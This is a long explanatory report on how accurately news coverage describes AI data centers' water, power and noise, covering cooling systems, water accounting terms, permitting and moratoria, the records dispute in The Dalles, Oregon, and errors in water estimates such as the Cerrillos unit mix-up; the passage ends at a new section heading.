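# How accurate is news coverage of AI data centers' water, power and noise, and how does it affect what gets built?

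## What a data center uses and who decides whether it is built

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. An AI data center holds mostly specialized chips that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Those chips draw more power than ordinary servers and sit closer together, so an AI site needs a lot of electricity in a small area. Operators and utilities state the size of a site in megawatts (MW), a measure of electric power. A site's load is the power it actually draws, which is usually less than the capacity the developer announced or requested. The industry calls the largest sites hyperscale, and most of them serve a few companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

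People who live near a proposed data center tend to object to its power demand, water use and noise. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 moratoria and other local restrictions in 445 US counties through October 2026, 534 of them from 2026. The arguments for these restrictions depend on quantities, which are easy to misread without some idea of how a data center works.

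### How the heat leaves

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat, because chips do no mechanical work and only a trivial part of the energy leaves the building as signals in a cable. Engineers therefore size the cooling to match the computing load. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, counts each megawatt of computing as a megawatt of heat to remove, then allows 10 percent for losses in the power equipment and a further 20 percent for safety. The cooling machinery needs electricity too. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity divided by what the computers use, so a site with a PUE of 2.0 uses one watt for cooling and other overhead for every watt of computing.

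In a conventional data center, heat passes through three loops. In the equipment loop, air or liquid flows through the computer racks and picks up heat from the chips. A heat exchanger transfers this heat to chilled water in the building loop without mixing the two streams. A refrigeration machine called a chiller then cools the water again and moves the heat to the outdoor loop, which carries it outside. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes the same path, from racks to chilled water to a cooling tower.

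Most of the evaporation happens in the cooling tower. Warm water from the outdoor loop falls as spray while fans draw air up through it, and the water that evaporates carries away roughly two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat per liter. Minerals build up in the water that remains, so operators regularly drain some of it and add fresh water. Some sites also spray water into the air that cools the racks or the outdoor equipment, and many humidify their computer halls to prevent static.

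A dry cooler avoids the evaporation by using fans to blow outside air across pipes full of warm liquid, as in a car radiator. It usually uses more electricity, because air alone removes heat less effectively and the chillers have to run harder. Google, which cools with water at its Oregon campuses, has put the cooling overhead at one of them at 6 percent, against an industry average of 57 percent. AI hardware may reduce the extra electricity that dry cooling needs. Some of the newest racks can run on liquid as warm as 45°C, and by Masanet's rule of thumb a dry cooler can then cope with outdoor air of up to 40°C without a chiller running. Most climates stay below that most of the time. Latitude Media, an energy news site, reported in June 2026 that Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all said they were moving their AI sites toward closed-loop cooling, though it was unclear how far they had got.

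An operator can truthfully call a data center "closed-loop" even if it evaporates water every warm day. The term describes a loop in which the same liquid keeps circulating, not the whole building. The building loop is always closed, and so is the equipment loop wherever it runs on liquid, but the outdoor loop can still end in an evaporative tower. In a closed-circuit tower, the loop's own liquid never leaves its pipes, but other water sprayed on the pipes evaporates. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil, makes the same distinction and advises assessors to judge the whole cooling system rather than its label. A 2025 industry survey put the closed-loop share of Brazil's data centers at about 80 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of them evaporate water.

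The "closed-loop" label can also be fair. QTS (2026), a data center developer, describes a design that is filled with water once and then needs no more for cooling, which is possible if the outdoor loop is dry. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW site takes at most 1.5 million liters, about what eight average American homes use indoors in a year. The site still needs water for restrooms and humidifiers.

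### Withdrawal, input and consumption

Water "use" can mean withdrawal, input or consumption, and these differ in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,200 people where Google has run data centers since 2006. *Withdrawal* is the water the city takes from nature. Almost 85 percent of it comes from the Dog River and the rest from wells, according to Ehrlich (2026), *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*. *Input* is the water that reaches Google's property, which the city meters and bills. The withdrawal behind it is somewhat larger because pipes leak. In 2021 the input was 355 million gallons, or 29 percent of the water the city supplied, according to city records in WaterWatch of Oregon's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, a repost of a story from The Oregonian. *Consumption* is input minus what the site discharges, and it is mostly evaporated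 water. Google put its consumption in The Dalles that year at almost 275 million gallons, so roughly 80 million gallons should have gone down the drain.

Both numbers are sound, but reporters swapped the words "consuming" and "using." ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply* reported that Google was "consuming" about 355 million gallons, which was the amount it used. TechRadar's *Google's data center water usage is revealed* reported that Google was "using" 274.5 million gallons, which was the amount it consumed. A reader of both could have concluded that one outlet was wrong by about 80 million gallons.

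Water figures in company reports can also be hard to compare. Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) defines consumption as withdrawal minus discharge, and bases withdrawal on meter readings and invoices where they exist. For a site on city water, that withdrawal figure is input in Masanet's terms. Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water* explains that Google reports both withdrawal and consumption for its Nebraska data centers, while Meta reports withdrawal. Government Technology gives 532 million gallons withdrawn and 416.9 million consumed at Google's Papillion site in 2024. Comparing Google's consumption there with Meta's withdrawal would understate Google's relative water use by about a fifth.

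The water use described so far is *direct*, meaning it happens at the site. *Indirect* use is the water lost in generating the site's electricity, as power plants evaporate cooling water and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to the air. If a data center switches to dry coolers and draws more power to run them, part of its water use moves to the power plant. Analysts without a meter reading usually estimate direct use by multiplying the electricity the computers use by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters used at the site per kilowatt-hour of computing.

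### Six kinds of error

Published figures on data centers tend to go wrong in a handful of ways:

- Wrong unit: the number is right but belongs to another quantity, such as "consumed" beside a figure for delivered water.
- Wrong boundary: a figure for the site alone stands in for one that includes the power plants, or the reverse.
- Permitted maximum as actual use: the most a site may draw under its permit or contract appears as what it does draw.
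- Average where the peak matters: a yearly average answers a question about the hottest day, which sets the size of pipes and plants.
- No time period or comparison: a total appears without "per day" or "per year", or with nothing to show whether it is large.
- Harm without a test of cause: someone blames a dry well or a higher bill on a data center without checking what else could explain it.

Records from Botetourt County, Virginia, show that officials agreed to supply a planned Google campus with up to 2 million gallons of water a day by January 2028, and possibly 8 million later. In response, Ben Townsend, who runs infrastructure strategy and sustainability at Google, described the mistake of treating maximum use as actual use as the "peak capacity fallacy". He told Latitude Media that reading such a figure as year-round use is like assuming a car always travels at the top speed on its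 dial. Townsend has an obvious interest in the smaller number, but he is right that the two differ. The maximum still matters because a utility that has promised 2 million gallons must be able to deliver them on any day Google asks, so a low yearly average doesn't show whether the local supply is sufficient.

Comparisons need as much care as units. Google's Nebraska sites consumed about 732 million gallons of water in 2025. Flatwater Free Press reported that this is more than all the customers of Omaha's water utility use in an average week, and that it would irrigate 2,500 to 3,500 acres of corn in a state that irrigates about 9.1 million acres. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first makes the volume seem large and the second makes it seem small, so a writer who uses only one largely determines how readers react.

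### Who decides

The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) states that "no single agency approves a data center," and this is true well beyond Utah. A developer needs approvals from local government, utilities and state agencies, and often seeks several at once, so the order varies from project to project.

The process usually starts in private, when the developer chooses a site. The developer takes options on land and negotiates over tax breaks, sometimes through a shell company and under nondisclosure agreements. Companies defend this secrecy as a way to keep land prices from jumping. Miklian notes that residents often hear of a project only after these talks have begun. State regulators may hear even later. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources, for example, learns of a proposed data center only when the developer applies for a permit.

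The developer next needs a utility agreement, in which a power company commits to serve the site. In Minnesota a data center needs an approved interconnection agreement and an electric service agreement before it can connect, according to Minnesota Business First Stop's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*. Water agreements can involve large sums. In 2021 a Google subsidiary offered The Dalles $28.5 million worth of wells, storage tanks and pumps in return for deep tax cuts and a commitment to supply a set amount of water each year.

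The public has most of its say through zoning, the local rules on what can be built where. If the code already allows data centers on a parcel, planners call the use "by right", and local staff check the plans against the existing standards. In Utah that review generally involves no public hearing. If the code does not allow data centers there, the developer asks for a rezoning or for a special-use or conditional-use permit, which officials can refuse or approve with conditions. UC Davis describes these requests as a point of conflict and cites Lyon County, Nevada, where in 2025 the planning commission unanimously approved rezoning more than 500 acres of farmland for a data center campus, which caused local alarm about water.

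The public hearing is part of this stage. Miklian argues that a council that hears objections before it grants permits is still deciding whether to have the project at all. Once it has granted them, the developer holds rights under the rules in force at the time, and the debate shifts to the terms of the project.

The state environmental permits a data center needs depend on its equipment and its water source. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and those need air permits. Maryland requires a community meeting and a comment period for each one, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment, and Utah allows at least 30 days for comment. A site that pumps its own water generally needs a state permit or water right, while one that buys from a city usually relies on the city's. Minnesota asks water permit applicants for their annual volume, seasonal pattern, daily average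 and peak demand.

Different agencies regulate different effects of a data center. According to the Oklahoma Department of Environmental Quality's *DEQ Information on Data Centers*, the department cannot regulate noise, light, the quantity of water a site uses, or electric rates. Another state board controls water quantity. Cities and counties handle most noise regulation and set their own decibel limits.

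The last decision-maker is the state utility commission, which approves electricity rates and so decides how a power company's costs are divided among households, businesses and large users. It may also review contracts with very large customers. In Utah, this review can apply to a project expected to reach 100 MW within five years. The commission conducts the review in a public docket, but state law doesn't require a separate notice or comment period for the project. Legislatures can also change who decides, as West Virginia's did in 2025 when it exempted certified data centers from local zoning and noise ordinances.

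### What a moratorium does

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving new projects. Under land-use law, according to Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), officials must also use the time to study the matter or write rules, and the halt must address an identified concern. A moratorium without an end date is effectively a ban, and courts scrutinize it more closely. Larimer County, Colorado, stopped taking applications in January 2026 for a typical reason: its land use code had no rules on data centers, and staff needed time to write some, according to the county's *Data Center Regulations*. Lexington, Kentucky, paused permits, development plans and zone changes, and its council extended the pause for another year in October 2026, according to the city's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). The median moratorium lasts one year. Virginia and Pennsylvania do not let local governments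 impose moratoria.

Bommarito examined 348 moratorium texts, covering solar, wind and battery storage as well as data centers, and found no exemptions in 77 percent of them. The most common specific exemptions were for projects already approved (9 percent of all the texts), existing facilities (6 percent), applications already filed (5 percent) and sites below a certain size (4 percent). Even without an exemption, a developer with a permit may have a legal right to go ahead.

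Exempting a single project from a moratorium causes the most trouble. *Arkansas' most populous county approves data center moratorium, but with exemption* (Vrbin, 2026) reports that the governing body of Pulaski County adopted a yearlong pause in May 2026 and narrowly voted to exempt one of the projects that had provoked the backlash. In Maine, the legislature passed a moratorium on sites above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it did not exempt a development under way at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government.

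Durham County, North Carolina, exempted data centers under 100,000 square feet from its nine-month moratorium. In *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*, the river protection group Haw River Assembly objected that floor area is a poor guide to a site's effect on a river, because water demand follows megawatts. Megawatts are only a rough guide to water use, which also depends heavily on the outdoor cooling loop, but they do measure electricity demand, and a small building with AI chips can draw a great deal of power.

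## Utility and permit records, and why many are withheld

Most arguments about a data center's water or electricity use concern a number that somebody has already recorded. The city that sells the water meters it, the power company bills for the electricity, and state agencies keep the permits. Each record covers something narrow, and people often quote it as if it covered something else.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
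|---|---|---|---|
| Water meter readings and bills | City or regional water utility | Water input over each billing period | Discharge, and therefore consumption; often the peak day |
| Water service agreement | Water utility and developer | The most the utility has promised to deliver | Actual use |
| Discharge permit | State environmental agency, or the city for sewer connections | Limits on wastewater, and any violations | Evaporated water |
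| Groundwater permit or water right | State water agency | The most a site may pump, and from where | Effects on neighboring wells |
| Power contract | Power company, sometimes the state utility commission | Capacity reserved for the site | Metered load |
| Rate-case filings | State utility commission | How a power company divides its costs among classes of customer | Any one customer's bill |
| Air permit for generators | State or local air agency | Number and size of the backup engines | The site's normal load from the grid |
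| Noise study | Local planning office | Predicted sound levels around the site | Sound levels after the site opens |

A data center's water meter is the best evidence of its direct water use, because the utility reads it and bills by it. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) reports that DeKalb, Illinois, caps a Meta data center at 200,000 gallons a day and that city staff read its meter as they do every other customer's. The public knows the cap but not the readings. A meter helps only if the utility knows it is there, as a Georgia county learned in 2025 when it traced unbilled water to a data center campus.

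Before a data center opens, there is no water use to meter, so the public figure is the developer's projection, which can change. For Project Cardinal, a 14-building campus planned in Yorkville, Illinois, the developers first projected 500,000 gallons a day. The figure fell to 310,000 in a September 2025 filing, rose to 350,000 at a council presentation a month later, and was 42,500 by July 2026, after a change to air cooling. A story that accurately quoted the first projection would now give a figure almost twelve times the current one. The city has since set penalties for using more than 71,400 gallons in a day, which limits water use but doesn't make the actual amount public.

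Permit records can mislead too. A site that pumps everything its permit allows is still in compliance, which is why Sultana and Ahmed treat compliance as a minimum rather than evidence of good stewardship. The files also list only what somebody applied for. Gioino (2026) reported in *America’s data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price* that in 2025 Iowa officials found 40 unpermitted wells at a QTS site in Cedar Rapids.

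The Dalles, Oregon, is one of the few places where outsiders can compare a company's figure for its water use with the city's. Google reported withdrawing 358.3 million gallons there in 2021, according to The Blaze, which is within 1 percent of the 355 million the city recorded. It took more than a year to get the city's figure.

### How officials come to refuse

Developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before describing a project to them. The officials promise to protect whatever the company regards as secret. The state's public records law still applies, but when a resident or reporter requests a project document, the officials claim an exemption in that law, usually for trade secrets or proprietary business information.

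Code names hinder records requests before they are made, since it is hard to ask for records about a company you can't identify. Google came to The Dalles in 2004 as "Design LLC", according to Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?*, and city officials signed confidentiality agreements so strict that they avoided saying "Google" even after the local newspaper had printed the name. Years later, contractors there were still telling people that they worked for "Project Triple 12". Google described code names as standard practice in construction, but business owners in Prineville, another Oregon data center town, told Fortune that contractors for Facebook and Apple make no secret of whom they work for.

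### The Dalles

In 2021 Google wanted to add two buildings in The Dalles and negotiated a new water agreement with the city. Parks (2021), in *Residents seek more transparency from Google in water deal with The Dalles*, reported that the company barred city officials from disclosing how much water the expansion would need. According to CJR's *‘The Largest Hay Shed in Oregon’?* (2026), Mike Rogoway, a business reporter at The Oregonian, emailed the city that September to ask how much water Google already used. The city treated the email as a formal records request, and the city attorney refused it the same day, saying the figure was Google's trade secret. This surprised Rogoway, who had easily obtained figures for Apple, Facebook and Intel from other Oregon cities.

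Some council members knew no more than he did. The last page of the 26-page agreement gave the maximum amount of water Google could draw in the future, but staff had blacked it out. Council member Darcy Long told Fortune that she saw the figures only after signing her own NDA. By November, every member knew the number but residents still did not, and the council approved the deal unanimously.

The Oregonian appealed to the Wasco County district attorney, who reviews denied records requests under Oregon law. He ordered the city to release the past figures, reasoning that a total shows how much water a site uses but not how its cooling works. The city responded by suing Rogoway and the newspaper in what lawyers call a reverse public records suit.

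Google's confidentiality agreements with The Dalles required the company to reimburse any legal expenses the city incurred in protecting what Google called a trade secret. When the case ended, The Blaze reported that Google was covering $106,000 in costs for the city and $53,000 for the newspaper's lawyers. Fortune later reported that the city had billed Google more than $215,000. Two outside experts on dealings between companies and local governments told the magazine they had never seen such an arrangement.

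The suit ended in December 2022. Mayor Richard Mays told Fortune that the city had been ready to continue and that Google's change of mind came "out of the blue". The council had authorized a settlement in November, the same month Google published water figures for its data center sites. A spokesperson told The Oregonian that the timing was probably a coincidence. Under the settlement, the city handed over annual figures for 2012 to 2021 and agreed to release later years on request, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles*.

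They included the 355 million gallons for 2021, which was 29 percent of the city's total. Many outlets repeat this as "about a quarter", which is slightly low.

Two versions of Gioino's May 2026 Fortune story describe Google's water use differently. In one, Google's 355 million gallons is roughly a quarter of the city's total water "used" in 2021, which the records support. In the other, it is a quarter of the city's total water "supply". The two agree if "supply" means the water the utility delivered, but most readers would take it to mean the water available. Fortune's own earlier feature put the available water at 10 million gallons a day, and Google used just under 1 million gallons a day in 2021, or about a tenth of it.

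Because of the settlement, reporters can now update the figure every year. Google used 104 million gallons in 2012. *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022) lists 233 million for 2019 and 280 million for 2020. *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026) cites city data showing 384 million for 2023 and 434 million for 2024. *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (OregonLive, 2026) reports nearly 550 million gallons for 2025, up 26 percent in a year and almost 40 percent of all the water the city used. A story that still cites 355 million, as Gioino's does, is accurate for 2021 but understates current use by more than a third.

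Records also allowed both sides to correct each other. In January 2026 Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) reported on the city's plan to enlarge its reservoir, and a retired public works director, Dave Anderson, called the story "egregiously misleading". OPB rechecked it line by line. Anderson was right that Google had given the city only part of an old smelter's groundwater rights, so OPB had overstated how much the city could now pump. OPB also found a mistake that Anderson had missed, which had favored the city. It had reported that residential water rates would rise 7 percent by 2036, but the city's plan projected 99 percent. Official figures for the share of city water that comes from the Dog River also varied, from about 78 to 85 percent.

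It is still unclear from the records why the city wants the bigger reservoir. Its 2024 water plan allows for an unnamed industrial user needing about 1 million gallons a day. Ehrlich pointed out that Google uses roughly this much, but Anderson replied that the unnamed user is not Google. Google's own projections of its future use might help answer the question, but Rogoway told CJR in July 2026 that he could not get them.

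### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

A company buying land can reasonably want secrecy to keep prices down, but that cannot explain why a water contract stays secret after the sale. In Botetourt County, Virginia, officials announced in June 2025 that Google had bought 312 acres. The regional water authority approved two agreements for the site that September, then blacked out the water volumes when a local news outlet, The Roanoke Rambler, asked for copies.

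The Rambler sued, and a judge ordered the documents' release in November. Google then opposed disclosure in court, as The Roanoke Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret* reported. The authority released the documents in February 2026, days before a contempt hearing. A little over three years earlier, Google had said it would stop treating site-level water use as a trade secret. The company can fairly reply, though, that its promise covered past water use, while the Botetourt contracts concerned possible future use.

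The trade-secret argument is that rivals could work out a site's computing capacity, or how Google cools it, from its water use. The argument has some merit, because an analyst who knows a site's water use and guesses its liters per kilowatt-hour can estimate its electricity use. But that ratio varies so much with cooling design and weather that the estimate would be rough, and a competitor could probably learn more from a generator permit. Local officials quickly gave Rogoway the water figures for Amazon's large complex 80 miles east of The Dalles, and Amazon had not asked them to keep the figures private. A former data center executive told Fortune that the big cloud companies can largely infer one another's designs anyway. Google eventually decided that its sites varied enough that publishing their water use would reveal little, and it now publishes figures for 23 US locations.

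Google's Ben Townsend also cites the "peak capacity fallacy", the mistake of reading a contract's maximum as expected use, as a reason to keep contracts confidential. Withholding a contract is a poor way to prevent that mistake, because when a court orders its release, the public sees the maximum without the expected use, as happened in Botetourt. Companies could make misreading much less likely by publishing their expected annual use beside the maximum.

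Secrecy can also make a small number look suspicious. In April 2026, Hillsboro, Oregon, published a page of answers compiled from seven records requests. Its data centers used about 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76 percent of the city's water (City of Hillsboro, 2026). Microsoft pledged this year not to use NDAs with local governments. WaterWatch's *Trust Issues Rise to the Surface in The Dalles Water Dispute* quotes Anderson as saying that The Dalles had been open in 2021 about "everything except that water quantity number". Even that city opened a data center FAQ page in November 2026.

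### What operators have to report

When the law requires operators to publish a figure, nobody has to sue for it, but operators still publish most of the available figures voluntarily. Masanet counts more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water use introduced since January 2025, though many such proposals are never adopted. Illinois's POWER Act, which would have required the largest sites to report water use every quarter, failed to pass before the 2026 session ended.

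Federal energy statistics don't show how much electricity a single data center uses. The Energy Information Administration's annual survey of power companies collects electricity sales by customer class, and data centers generally fall into the commercial class with offices and shops.

The European Union requires more reporting, under a 2024 regulation that is part of its Energy Efficiency Directive rules. Operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report each site's energy use, water use and other measures to a European database every year. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps the individual entries confidential. The directive also requires member governments to make operators publish much of the same data themselves, but it exempts trade secrets, the same ground on which The Dalles refused Rogoway's request.

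Some operators could not immediately comply with a water reporting rule because they don't track their water use. Sultana and Ahmed cite a 2024 Uptime Institute survey in which only 41 percent of operators did. Voluntary schemes cover an even smaller share, with 270 of 5,381 US data centers holding the government's ENERGY STAR certificate. Masanet adds that the country may have around 13,000 midsize data centers run by companies outside the technology industry, many of which may never disclose anything.

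Google publishes its annual water consumption by location. Latitude Media reports that Meta, Amazon and Microsoft do not. *Beyond PUE* contradicts itself about Meta, stating in one place that the company publishes only company-wide totals and in another that it reports each site's annual withdrawals. The Nebraska reporting described earlier found site-level withdrawal figures from Meta, so Meta most likely publishes withdrawals by site and consumption only as a company-wide total.

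Even an accurate annual total doesn't show how much water a data center uses on the hottest day. Water Foundation's *Water &amp; Data Centers* (2026) therefore proposes that companies report projected use, actual use, consumption and peak demand. All four figures are needed. In The Dalles, for example, residents can now look up how much water Google used last year, but they still don't know how much the city has promised the company.

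### Proposals for local audits

Sultana and Ahmed would go beyond reporting and have independent auditors score each site every quarter on its use of local resources. They object to PUE and WUE mainly because the ratios ignore location, so a site that drains a stressed aquifer can score the same as one that runs on recycled wastewater. In their system, water stewardship would count for 25 percent of the score; energy efficiency, carbon and renewable power, and local disclosure for 20 percent each; and regulatory compliance for 15 percent. Water would count for more in dry regions. An unresolved major violation would cap the total at 40 out of 100, so a company could not offset it with good marks in other categories.

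The most useful part is a scale for the quality of the evidence behind each number. Level 0 means no public data, Level 1 is a projection that nothing enforces, and Level 2 is a contractual cap with penalties. Yorkville is rated Level 2. DeKalb is rated Level 3 because the city's own meter verifies the cap, though the totals stay private. At Level 4, an auditor has direct access to the readings under contract. Each score would appear beside the lowest level among its inputs, so readers could see if one input was a guess even when the other four were measured. Newspapers could use the scale without waiting for auditors, to show readers whether a figure came from a meter, a contract or a press release.

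The two researchers tried the method on three Illinois projects and could not complete a score for any of them from public records. The weakest case was a 600 MW CyrusOne project in Sangamon County, which the county board approved by 17 votes to 10 in April 2026, with every member's vote on record. At the time of writing, public records showed no water cap or metering arrangement for the project, and only a stated intention to use closed-loop cooling.

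The researchers chose the weights by their own judgment, and they acknowledge that the cap of 40 needs calibration. The evidence scale also has no level that fits The Dalles, which ranks above DeKalb because it has a city meter and public annual totals, but has no auditor with live access. A published yearly reading may well be more useful to residents than a stream of data that only an auditor under contract can see. County boards could get yearly readings now by making their publication a condition of the permit.

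## How water estimates are made and how they go wrong

When nobody publishes a meter reading, the water figure in a news story usually starts as a multiplication. An analyst takes the electricity that a data center's computers use and converts it into water twice, once for the cooling on site and once for the power plants:

> water = equipment electricity × WUE + equipment electricity × PUE × water per kWh generated

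A data center's direct water use is the energy its computers use multiplied by its WUE, the liters of water the site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing. Its indirect use is the computers' energy multiplied by the PUE, which accounts for the electricity used by fans, pumps and chillers, and by the water that power plants lose per kilowatt-hour they generate. If the computers use 1 million kWh, the WUE is 1, the PUE is 1.2 and the power plants lose 2 liters per kWh, the site uses 1 million liters and the power plants lose 2.4 million.

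An operator with meters can calculate its WUE from measured water and electricity use. Jean Zay, a French supercomputer with warm-water cooling, took in 3,000 cubic meters of city water in a year and evaporated half of it, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Dividing the evaporated water by 21.9 million kWh of electricity gives a WUE of 0.07 liters per kWh, while dividing all the delivered water gives 0.14. Both numbers can be called WUE because the international standard has one version that counts input and another that counts consumption. An analyst who borrows a WUE without checking which version it is could be off by a factor of two.

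### Two answers for 2030

Masanet reviewed 31 studies that estimate data center water use for a city, state, country or the world. To show how much estimates depend on their inputs, he calculated US data centers' water consumption in 2030 using the highest and lowest national values he could find in those studies. For electricity, he used a high and a low scenario from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body.

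| | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment electricity | 612 TWh | 295 TWh |
| WUE (liters per kWh) | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| **Direct consumption** | **1.53 trillion liters** | **0.065 trillion liters** |
| PUE | 1.75 | 1.04 |
| Liters per kWh generated | 7.6 | 1.11 |
| **Indirect consumption** | **8.14 trillion liters** | **0.34 trillion liters** |
| **Total** | **9.67 trillion liters** | **0.41 trillion liters** |

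The high total is roughly 24 times the low one. Electricity demand accounts for only a factor of two. Most of the gap comes from the water counted for each kilowatt-hour of computing, which is 15.8 liters in the high case and 1.4 in the low one.

Some of that difference reflects uncertainty about the future. The analysts who estimated a WUE of 2.5 assumed that most racks would still use air cooling in 2030, with evaporation outdoors, while those who estimated 0.22 assumed a large shift to liquid cooling. Other differences come from old data. A 2025 projection took its figure of 7.6 liters per kWh from a 2016 report, which relied on a 2003 paper that used data from 1995 to 2000.

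The 24-fold spread shows how much an analyst's choices can change the result, and it isn't a forecast range. The high case looks particularly unlikely. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* reports a United Nations projection of 9.3 trillion liters for all the world's data centers in 2030, which is less than the high case for the United States alone.

### How much water to charge to a dam

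The biggest choice is how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to hydropower. Gross accounting counts all of the evaporation, while net accounting subtracts what the land would have lost without the dam. Many reservoirs also store irrigation water, control floods or are used for boating, so the analyst must decide how to divide the evaporation among all the uses.

US hydropower uses 4.32 liters of water per kWh if net evaporation is split equally among all of a dam's uses, and 84 liters, about twenty times as much, if gross evaporation is attributed entirely to electricity. On a grid that gets 6 percent of its power from dams, the lower figure adds about 0.26 liters to the average kilowatt-hour and the higher one adds 5. That could explain most of the gap between the high case of 7.6 liters per kWh and the low case of 1.11, which leaves out hydropower.

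Either convention can be reasonable, so readers need to know which one an analyst used. But 85 percent of the studies that estimated indirect use didn't mention the issue.

### How the studies scored

Masanet scored the 31 studies against 14 practices, giving 3 for strong alignment, 2 for moderate and 1 for weak or none. The studies scored highest for stating what they covered, averaging 2.5, and lowest for explaining how they accounted for hydropower, averaging 1.2. They averaged 1.35 for using inputs that suited the places, years and cooling systems in question. Four fifths of the studies that needed a figure for water usage effectiveness (WUE) used one that did not clearly fit.

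Only 35 percent of the studies clearly defined the kind of water use they were estimating, and vague words such as "footprint" and "usage" outnumbered "withdrawal" and "consumption" by nearly 1.5 to 1. A reporter who changes "usage" to "consumption" may be guessing at a distinction the analyst never made. Eighteen studies compared their results with a familiar use of water, but only seven made a like-for-like comparison and cited a source. A typical error is to compare a data center's consumption with the 138 gallons an average American home takes in each day for indoor use, most of which goes back down the drain rather than being consumed.

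About a third of the studies neither calculated nor discussed their uncertainty, and the scores did not clearly improve over time. Only four of the 13 studies that appeared in 2026 had passed peer review by mid-September, but journalists often cite the others.

Of the 27 studies that estimated direct water use, ten took their values for water usage effectiveness (WUE) from simulations that go back to one 2020 model, and ten used values that go back to two estimates from 2016. Four gave no source, and only three used figures that operators had recently reported or advertised. Agreement among several of these studies is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since their WUE values may come from the same source.

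Masanet coauthored the 2020 model, so he was partly grading the use of his own work. The scores are also one reviewer's judgment, although he published his reasons for each. They measure how well analysts documented and justified their numbers, and a careful study can still get the total wrong.

### A thousand times, or 1.045 times

*Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao (2025), said that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents. That ratio was a thousand times too large, and the error began in a utility's own record. Hao published a correction with the arithmetic in December 2025.

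Google's environmental filing in Chile gave a figure of 169 liters per second, or 5,329,584,000 liters a year. That is 1.045 times the amount residents used in 2019, which was about 5,097,946,000 liters. The municipal water service had reported the residents' use as 5,097,946 liters, but that number was really in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. Using the mislabeled number gives a ratio of 1,045.

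Calculating water use per person would have exposed the problem. The original figure works out to 0.16 liters per resident per day, less than a glass of water for all drinking, cooking and washing. The corrected figure works out to 159 liters, close to the Chilean average of 180.

Hao had noticed that the number looked odd. She told a critic online that it came from a response to a records request, and that her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, had asked the water service whether it had confused liters with cubic meters. The service never answered. The two then asked other journalists and organizations that had followed the story, and Hao kept the figure after they confirmed it, though these sources may well have been relying on the same document.

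The critic was Andy Masley, a blogger who then ran a Washington, D.C., group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), he spotted the implausible ratio and guessed its cause. According to WIRED, an AI industry group has promoted one of his posts, and he denies that the industry pays him. His main point about the units was right, and Hao thanked him publicly.

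He also found that Hao had used the wrong word in writing that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had given that range for water withdrawn, most of which power plants return to rivers. They estimated consumption at 100 billion to 158 billion gallons, about a tenth as much. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and made clear that the total covers power plants as well as cooling.

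### Permitted or expected draw

Masley's own ratio for Cerrillos was 0.22, which differs from Hao's by more than the unit correction. He argued that 169 liters per second was the most Google could draw, and that readers would take it for normal use. He based his estimate of normal use on Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which he wrote had the same daily limit and had used about 20 percent of it, or 275 million gallons in a year. For Cerrillos he estimated roughly 1 million gallons a day. He put that at 3 percent of the water sold by a local system serving about 650,000 people, or the use of 19,500 residents. The 0.22 appears to be 19,500 divided by 88,000.

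He put 1 million gallons a day at 1.77 billion liters a year, but it is about 1.4 billion. The correct figure lowers his ratio to about 0.19. Dividing the same volume by the residential use in Hao's correction gives 0.27.

The discount itself is less reliable. The 275 million gallons is what Google consumed in 2021, but a limit on draw applies to deliveries, which were 355 million gallons that year and nearly 550 million in 2025. Using the 2025 deliveries in Masley's method would double the ratio, to about 40% of what the residents of Cerrillos use.

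Hao kept the permitted figure, arguing that scientists have no agreed discount for a site that doesn't exist yet, so any choice would be speculation. She also pointed out that operators can ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the authorized water use of three existing data centers by 48 percent, citing climate change. In Hao's corrected sentence, the data center "could use" more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

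That sentence is accurate, and it gives the figure a town needs when deciding how much water it can promise. In an ordinary year, though, water use is more likely to be between 0.2 and 0.4, if The Dalles is a fair model. A writer could give both figures in two sentences. Even the lower figure is a large demand from one customer in a country with a long drought. Google paused the project in 2024 and later halted it, after a court ordered the company to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

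### A bottle of water per email

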